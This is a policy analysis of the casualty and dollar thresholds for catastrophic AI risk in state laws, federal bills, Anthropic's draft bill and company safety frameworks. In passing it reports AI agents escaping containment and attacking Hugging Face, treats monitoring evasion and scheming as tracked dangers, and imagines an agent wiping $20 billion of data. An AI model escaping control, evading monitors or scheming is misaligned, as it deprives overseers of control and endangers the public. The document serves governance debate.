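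The main argument against a limit is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce one. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and the cyber estimates above support it, with two plausible success rates that differ by a factor of seven. A limit would also reward companies for optimistic assumptions. A developer that estimated a risk at 1 in 4,000 a year could bring the estimate to 1 in 5,000 by cutting any one input by a fifth, and an auditor would struggle to prove the change unreasonable. Legislators would have to decide how to weigh a model's benefits, such as new medicines, against a small chance of disaster. Finally, a limit on each model would not cap the total risk, since ten models each at 1 in 5,000 would together create a risk of about 1 in 500.

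Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways its model could lead to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the estimated risk becomes too high. They want the risk estimate to inform the decision without settling it automatically.

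This is sound advice, but it doesn't remove the measurement problem. In the chemical example, suppose the developer accepts a 5 percent yearly chance of an attack that its model helps with. If eight groups use the model and a quarter of successful attacks exceed 50 casualties, the risk reaches 5 percent when the users' success rate is about 2.6 percent, compared with 2 percent without the model. No existing test can distinguish those two rates, so the developer would have to set its capability threshold well below the calculated level or admit that the threshold is mostly a matter of judgement.

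For now, it would be better for the AI laws to require a probability estimate without setting a limit on it. A developer would publish the chance that harm exceeds the statutory threshold and one or two much higher thresholds, along with a range, its main assumptions and the baseline it used. This would suit laws meant to produce evidence, and a wide range would not be a problem because developers would not have to keep their estimates below a particular number. Outside experts could also see which input caused two companies' estimates to differ.

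Developers would still have some reason to resist giving a number. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a numerical estimate is easier to challenge than a verbal description. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, but it would not stop victims of a later disaster from citing the estimate in a negligence suit as proof that the company had foreseen the danger.

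## The severity lines that developers and outside assessors use

OpenAI set a severity threshold before either state passed its law, and it is far higher than the statutory one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the voluntary policy under which the company tests new models for dangerous abilities, counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times the statutory one for casualties and 200 times for economic damage.

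### The companies' figures

OpenAI's dollar figure dates from 2023, when its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The April 2025 version changed "many" to "thousands". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It doesn't appear to have published a new severity figure since then. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes judging at each stage of development whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access", a test based on the model rather than the size of a disaster.

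In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53. It adopts the statutory definition of catastrophic risk by reference but also paraphrases it as "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses", which leaves out serious injuries. The Tokyo subway attack killed fewer than 15 people, so its casualties fall below the paraphrased threshold but probably meet the statutory one. The omission shouldn't change OpenAI's duties, because the full definition still applies and the word "including" introduces the paraphrase. But an employee who worked only from the paraphrase could overlook an attack that the law covers.

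xAI replaced its own figure with the law's. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, the company focused on user requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Those are the numbers in the July draft of SB 53, although xAI counted only deaths and California had already agreed to lower its figure to 50. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) brought in catastrophic risk "as defined in the TFAIA", an abbreviation of SB 53's formal title.

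Anthropic, like OpenAI, has separate legal and voluntary documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon in the statute, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its announcement lists these risks but gives no severity figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains voluntary, and the company reserves the right to let it differ from legal requirements. Anthropic seems content with the statutory figures, since it recommended a definition in line with SB 53's in a June policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026).

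Google DeepMind has described severe harm without giving a number. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes a 2025 research paper in which the company wrote of "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold unspecified. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety policies among twelve from the industry. OpenAI credits Meta's policy as one source of its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

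| Document | Date | Severity figure or wording | Use of the statutory definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Has its own, much higher line |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or loss | Adopts it by reference, but paraphrases it without serious injuries |
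| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | No figure in the company's announcement | Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages | Has its own line, close to an early draft of SB 53 |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 2025 | The statutory figures | Adopts it by reference |
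| Google DeepMind, research paper quoted in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | April 2025 | Incidents that "significantly harm humanity" | Has its own wording, with no figure |

### Why OpenAI has two lines

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Under the policy, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

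In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because of how capable Astra might be at cyberattacks, and later that month a significant number of research projects were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such measures can hold up a lot of research, so a company might reasonably want a higher line for stopping its own research than a legislature wants for requiring a report.

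However, OpenAI's document for SB 53 also commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce them sufficiently. These risks include catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, so the commitment ties a release decision to harm on the scale of 50 people or $1 billion, which neither state's law does. Because SB 53 penalizes a large developer for not following its published framework, California could in principle enforce the commitment.

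In practice that would be difficult, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Other developers have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Adopting the statutory definition puts a number on "severe" but does not define "acceptable".

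A numerical threshold also lets outsiders see when a company changes it, as they could if OpenAI's rewritten policy went from "thousands" to "tens of thousands". Under the 2023 wording, "many individuals", a company could raise its threshold in practice without changing the text. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

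When a company keeps two documents, SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one published under that law. A commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore probably not enforceable in the same way, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever the company makes them.

### Outcomes between the two lines

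Suppose a group makes a nerve agent with step-by-step help from a model and uses it in an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 400. Those 430 casualties are more than eight times the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but they aren't severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, whose casualty threshold is in the thousands.

The gap is even wider for money. The NotPetya, Change Healthcare, Bybit and Jaguar Land Rover cyberattacks had combined headline costs of about $17 billion, less than a tenth of $200 billion. OpenAI counts economic damage, which is broader than property damage and would include a carmaker's lost production, but this makes little difference when the figure is so high. If an unsupervised agent wiped $20 billion of data from a cloud company, the loss would be twenty times the statutory threshold but still far below OpenAI's.

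OpenAI has legal duties in both cases, whether or not its voluntary policy counts the harm as severe. If the risk is foreseeable and material, OpenAI must address it in its SB 53 framework and transparency reports, and also in its confidential summaries for the state if the danger comes from internal use. It would have to report an actual attack of this kind as a critical safety incident.

The two meanings of "severe harm" could also mislead the public. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the phrase for a category that includes 50 deaths. If OpenAI announced that a model posed no meaningful risk of severe harm, someone who had read only that document would think the announcement covered the nerve agent attack, but a reader of the Preparedness Framework would not. Whether the announcement broke the law would depend on the rest of its wording, but OpenAI could avoid the problem by stating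 which definition it was using.

### Whether thresholds for large harms catch smaller ones

OpenAI's SB 53 framework sets a far lower severity line than its Preparedness Framework but keeps nearly the same capability thresholds. It sorts models into three tiers. For chemical and biological weapons, a Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. These descriptions repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and the top two cyber tiers are also nearly unchanged. So either the old thresholds already covered disasters with 51 casualties, or the new ones miss some of them.

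There is a good case that developers' thresholds already covered events near the statutory casualty figure, since a model that could help cause thousands of casualties could usually also help cause 51. Tier 2 depends on what a novice could make, and the same nerve agent can injure dozens of people or thousands. OpenAI associates its High threshold with more frequent chemical and biological terrorism using known agents. Past attacks of that kind were mostly small, so the threshold fits the statutory figure better than it fits OpenAI's own.

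OpenAI adds that its wider safety measures deal with many harms below its severity line. That is plausible, since a chatbot under ordinary usage rules can refuse to help someone build a small bomb, but a regulator can't learn from a general assurance which measures apply to which harms.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which dangers to test for. A danger becomes a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it meets all five. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path to severe harm and to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, it must be impossible to bring about in the same way with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the severity criterion, a danger that could plausibly injure 300 people but never 3,000 doesn't qualify.

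Radiological weapons may be an example. A device that scatters radioactive material through a station could seriously injure more than 50 people but far fewer than 2,000. The Preparedness Framework puts nuclear and radiological threats in a less developed "research category", partly because classified information is difficult to handle. The Frontier Governance Framework includes them in its list of risks, but its upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's explanation is that a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialized equipment. That is a sound reason to worry less about nuclear bombs, but a weak one for radiological devices, which need no fissile material or nuclear explosion.

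OpenAI prioritizes testing biological abilities because biological attacks could be worse than chemical ones, and its Preparedness Framework uses the results as indicators for the whole chemical and biological category. A model might be mediocre at virology and very good at chemical synthesis, in which case the biological tests would understate its danger. Different abilities don't always improve together. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) makes this point about less closely related abilities, noting that better hacking skills do little to change the risk that a model helps produce a biological hazard. Prioritizing biological tests makes sense if the aim is to prevent pandemics. It fits less well with a threshold of 50 casualties, since the sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo are among the few historical cases that plausibly meet it.

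The lowest tier also leaves some room for harm. A Tier 1 model may give "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters", and the salmonella attack in Oregon came close to the statutory line with simple methods. But much of what a Tier 1 model can offer would not create a catastrophic risk under the statute, which requires expert-level help and excludes public information.

The thresholds are a less reliable guide for autonomous crime. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers measure how close a model comes to expert performance and how well it can evade monitoring, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. The damage an agent can do also depends on what it has access to. A moderately skilled agent with permission to move a bank's money could lose or steal more than $1 billion, while a much better one in a sealed test environment might do no damage. OpenAI's November post takes access into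 account, and the tiers would be a better guide if they did the same.

The existing thresholds probably cover most chemical and biological attacks above the statutory line. It is less certain whether they cover radiological weapons and agents with broad access to valuable systems. OpenAI could check this by choosing a few scenarios just above the line, such as a radiological attack with 60 casualties and a theft of $1.2 billion, and testing whether a model capable of each would trigger a threshold.

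### What transparency reports need to contain

A company's results could show whether it had made such a check. OpenAI puts the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which is also its transparency report under SB 53, and publishes details in system cards. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control. However, it expresses these risks "where appropriate and practicable" as tiers, which describe what a model can do without specifying a number of victims or dollars.

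OpenAI could therefore report that a model had reached Tier 2 for biological and chemical risk and explain the tests behind that judgement without mentioning the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. That would probably satisfy SB 53, which requires a summary of the assessment and its results but doesn't prescribe a format. A reader could infer that the model might help a novice hurt more than 50 people with a known agent, but would learn nothing about radiological weapons.

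It is harder to interpret a result that keeps a model in Tier 1. The company may have concluded that the model poses no material risk of harm on the statutory scale, or it may have established only that the model lacks abilities first chosen with thousands of casualties in mind. The company could clarify which it found by adding one sentence to the report that gives the smallest disaster the assessment was meant to detect.

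### How outside reviewers chose a figure

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one meant to show that a model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no formal definition of severe harm in it.

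The safety case gave examples of dangerous abilities, such as persuasion and cyberattacks, and explained how a model might cause harm indirectly by sabotaging code, research or decisions. But it didn't set a threshold or classify the possible harms. The reviewers would have expected something closer to practice in medicine, where safety cases specify outcomes for patients, or in the car industry, which has scales for the severity of injuries.

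To continue their work, they built a definition from the RAISE Act and a scale from the British government's National Protective Security Authority. The scale assigns levels to the harm from a single incident.

| Source | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| British scale, "severe" level | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds of economic impact |
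| The reviewers' definition | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion of economic impact |

The reviewers took their casualty figure from the British scale and their dollar figure from New York's RAISE Act, but they counted economic impact instead of property damage. Their line is harder to meet than the RAISE Act's on casualties and easier to meet on financial loss. The Matsumoto sarin attack, with seven or eight deaths and about 600 people poisoned, falls below their line, though it probably meets the statutory one if hospital admissions count as serious injuries. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost about $2.5 billion, mostly in lost production, meets their line but probably not the statutory one. The reviewers don't explain why they chose 100 deaths rather than 50.

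Google DeepMind might object to the reviewers choosing a threshold for severe harm. The company's research paper, which the reviewers quote, says that a fatal self-driving car crash is not a severe harm, because ordinary cars crash regularly, and that the permanent destruction of humanity is one. It leaves everything in between for society to decide. This is reasonable in part, since a company shouldn't decide alone how much harm the public should tolerate. But nobody can test a safety case unless it specifies how large a harm it covers. The California and New York legislatures have since given a partial answer, although they chose their figures for disclosure laws and not as a general definition of severe harm.

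A lower threshold makes it harder to prove that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. A model that could not significantly harm humanity might still be able to wipe $1.2 billion worth of data, so the same safety case could meet Google DeepMind's wording but not the reviewers' definition.

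## The same figures in other laws and as a trigger for government action

Illinois was the third state to adopt the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. Two federal proposals also use the figures, partly to decide when the government may halt a model.

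| Law or bill | Severity threshold | Listed pathways | What the threshold helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evasion of control | What a developer must assess, disclose and in some cases report |
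| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Modelled on California's | The same, with yearly outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | The same | Non-public help with those weapons or a cyber weapon; the other two nearly unchanged | Disclosure, outside assessments, and whether the Commerce Secretary may halt a model |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages | A biological weapon; a cyberattack; evasion of the developer's control | Whether the Commerce Department may ask a judge to halt a model |

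### Illinois

The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker's law follows the California and New York models. A Senate amendment of 19 May (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) defines catastrophic risk in California's words, and also has no comma before "arising from a single incident". The engrossed bill on the General Assembly's website has the same definition.

The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check whether it followed its own framework. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and the maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according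 to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

Two other Illinois bills use the older casualty figures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, SB 3444, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in property, much like New York's repealed law. HB 3506 covers a "critical risk" to more than 100 people, so an attack with exactly 100 casualties would meet only SB 3444's figure. HB 3506 also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and non-trivial", the phrase xAI used in August 2025, and the developer's activity to "result in" the harm, which is a stronger causal link than a material contribution.

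### The FRONTIER Act

*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would also have required frameworks for handling "catastrophic risk", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

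The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps both figures but widens the weapons pathway. It adds cyber weapons to the list and requires only that the model's help be "not publicly available", rather than expert-level. If a hacker attacks a bank himself with a model's help, and his code counts as a cyber weapon, the bill would probably cover him, while SB 53 probably would not.

Unlike SB 53, the bill also has a comma before "arising from a single incident". The comma makes it easier to read the phrase as applying to casualties as well as dollar losses, which is already the more likely reading of the state laws.

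The bill would require developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report its agents' July escape within 72 hours of learning about it. Licensed outside organizations would also assess the largest developers at least every six months and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would consider the probability and magnitude of both, so how far a disaster might exceed the threshold would carry some weight.

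The bill makes new use of the figures as a trigger for emergency orders. After finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use without first getting a court's approval. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Apart from constitutional claims, a developer could not challenge an order in court until it was final, and a judge could then overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. Wilfully violating an order would be punishable by up to ten years in prison.

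The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This is a loose definition, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A model that could help someone build a nerve agent arguably presents a risk as soon as people can use it. If courts accepted that reading, the word "imminent" would do little to limit the Secretary's power, which would depend mostly on the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk.

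### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching its own draft bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company confirmed that the draft existed but would not say how widely it had shared the text, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

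Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review them regularly. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. The draft would forbid any other federal agency or officer to do so.

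The reported test is a "foreseeable, imminent risk", while SB 53 uses "foreseeable and material". A risk could be material but too distant to be imminent. The reported list of dangers is also shorter than California's. It includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, so a model that helped a group make sarin would not qualify unless it had also evaded control or carried out a cyberattack. The list also omits murder, extortion and theft. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out AI-powered fraud.

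News reports describe the money threshold as "damages", which could include lost production, while SB 53 counts only property damage or loss. The reporters were probably paraphrasing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the threshold came directly from California law, in a statement quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If so, the draft probably also has the single-incident requirement, although the news reports don't mention it. The comma before the single-incident phrase could matter more in the draft than in SB 53, because a developer facing suspension would have a strong reason to argue about it in court.

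### A disclosure line and an intervention line

Suppose tests show that a model will probably attack hospital networks within a month and cause about 30 deaths, with little damage to property. The expected harm is below the threshold in SB 53, so a developer might leave this danger out of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could still disclose the danger voluntarily, and California could still act against the danger under any other law.

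In Anthropic's draft, the same threshold would limit what the Commerce Department could do. Even a judge who fully accepted the test results could not suspend a model under the bill unless the department also showed a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damages. If the threshold is too high, a disclosure law gives the public less information, while a law on halting models could leave the government with no way to prevent deaths it foresees.

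An unnecessary suspension also does more harm than an unnecessary risk assessment, which wastes some staff time. The suspension could cost a company billions of dollars and take a useful tool away from millions of people. So it is reasonable to require more danger before halting a model than before asking for a report. But California did not have to weigh the harms of a suspension when it chose its figures, and the Assembly committee already considered those figures a "high threshold" for a disclosure bill.

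For the largest disasters, the word "imminent" would probably matter more than either figure. Suppose a model creates a 1 percent chance over the next year of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths, far more than in the hospital example. The pandemic would easily exceed the casualty threshold, but a judge might decide that a 1 percent chance spread over a year isn't imminent. Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to 10 would help in the hospital example, but it wouldn't affect whether the pandemic risk counts as imminent.

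### Nobody has to die first

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, a judge could suspend a model before it had hurt anyone, if the evidence showed that the danger was large and close enough. Some accounts give the impression that the government could act only after a disaster. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says the bill applies only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages "are on the line", which is easy to misread, although the article correctly describes the test as one of risk.

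For the same reason, past losses don't decide whether a model meets the test. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the recent AI incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in destruction. A small attack can still be evidence of a large risk. After the Hugging Face attack, the Commerce Department could have argued that agents able to coordinate for days against one company might soon do far more damage to another. The department might have lost, but not simply because the first attack caused little damage.

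Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argues that the Hugging Face attack "would not trigger anything" without $1 billion in damages or 50 deaths, though he thinks any reasonable person would agree that OpenAI should have had to report it. This is a good criticism of SB 53's incident rules, but it applies less to Anthropic's draft. According to Cimino, the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

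Mother Jones makes a different mistake when it concludes that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. Under the draft, the department could not use this power to block such a model, but the developer would still have to meet the testing and reporting requirements.

### The critics

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, objects less to the number 50 than to the legal test the department would have to meet. In a collection of reactions by thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says the department would have to show an imminent catastrophe and explain in detail why no alternative would prevent it, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement. The draft also tells the court to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer and others, but not the harm of leaving the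 model running.

Calvin adds that the draft seems to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophic harm. He concludes that the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law. This is the strongest criticism because it doesn't depend on whether 50 is a good number. A federal power that is hard to trigger could still be useful alongside state powers, but it does more harm if it replaces them.

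California is already using such powers in its suit against OpenAI, and the suit doesn't depend on the 50-person threshold. According to Mowshowitz, eight states are also asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. It is unclear how many of these claims the draft would block, since they concern harms of several sizes.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is more favorable. He calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and credits Anthropic with doing more than other leading AI companies. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives the government much less power to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. He also criticizes the lack of government licensing for evaluators, because without it companies could choose the least demanding ones.

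Bullock argues for the weaker emergency power because a president who disliked a company could abuse a stronger one. Anthropic has grounds to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and US export controls interrupted access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. An independent judge would be a sensible protection against a politically motivated order. But the risk of abuse doesn't justify the 50-person threshold, since a judge could also check the evidence for a threat to 20 people.

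In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of powerful models should be "blocked or reversed" if they fail to meet high standards of safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This test is broader than a casualty or dollar threshold because a model could fail it without an imminent disaster of any size.

### Cimino's reply

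In his statement, Cimino defends the threshold on the grounds that it comes from California law, doesn't free companies from liability, and doesn't restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He also says it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

He is right about where the figures came from. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill would formalize practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. But agreeing to disclose risks above a certain size is different from agreeing that the government may step in only above that size, so California's choice of threshold does little to support Anthropic's.

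Liability matters because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, but liability does much less once a disaster is close. A court can award compensation afterwards but can't undo the deaths, and a company might not have enough money to pay for a very large catastrophe.

Cimino's claim about other tools is harder to assess, because the draft reportedly bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act shows how the claim and the reported bar could both be partly true. Its exclusivity clause applies only when an official acts substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency with some other legal power could still use that power against a danger to 20 people, but only the Commerce Secretary could act against a danger to 2,000. If Anthropic's clause works the same way, the draft removes other agencies' powers only for the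 largest dangers.

Cimino compares the power to halt a model with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Under federal workplace safety law, the government asks a court to stop an imminent danger, and the court can act before hearing from the employer. This precedent supports Anthropic's use of a judge but not its threshold, because the workplace power doesn't require danger to more than 50 workers.

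Mowshowitz thinks even that procedure is too slow for AI, and wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, so an evaluator could have met a 72-hour deadline and still reported the danger after the attack was over. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be faster, but they would also give more power to a single official, the risk Anthropic's draft is meant to reduce.

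### Pre-emption

Both federal proposals would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would override these rules where they impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that its existing law isn't new, but the bill forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as to adopt them, which suggests that it covers laws already in force.

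Pre-emption would also make the figures harder to change. A state that thinks a threshold of 50 casualties is too high can now pass a disclosure law with a threshold of 10, which it probably could not do under either federal proposal. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise the computing, revenue and spending levels that determine which developers are covered, but only Congress could change the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

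Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, opposes pre-emption and argues that the draft also does not meet Anthropic's own condition for it. In its June framework, Anthropic said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores considers the draft weaker than those measures, and in some places weaker than existing state law, including in the types of risk it covers. The reported list of dangers supports him on the types of risk. Cimino says Anthropic will revise the language to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

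No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's bill. On 5 November 2026, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted another. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in that bill, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays reporting by Punchbowl.
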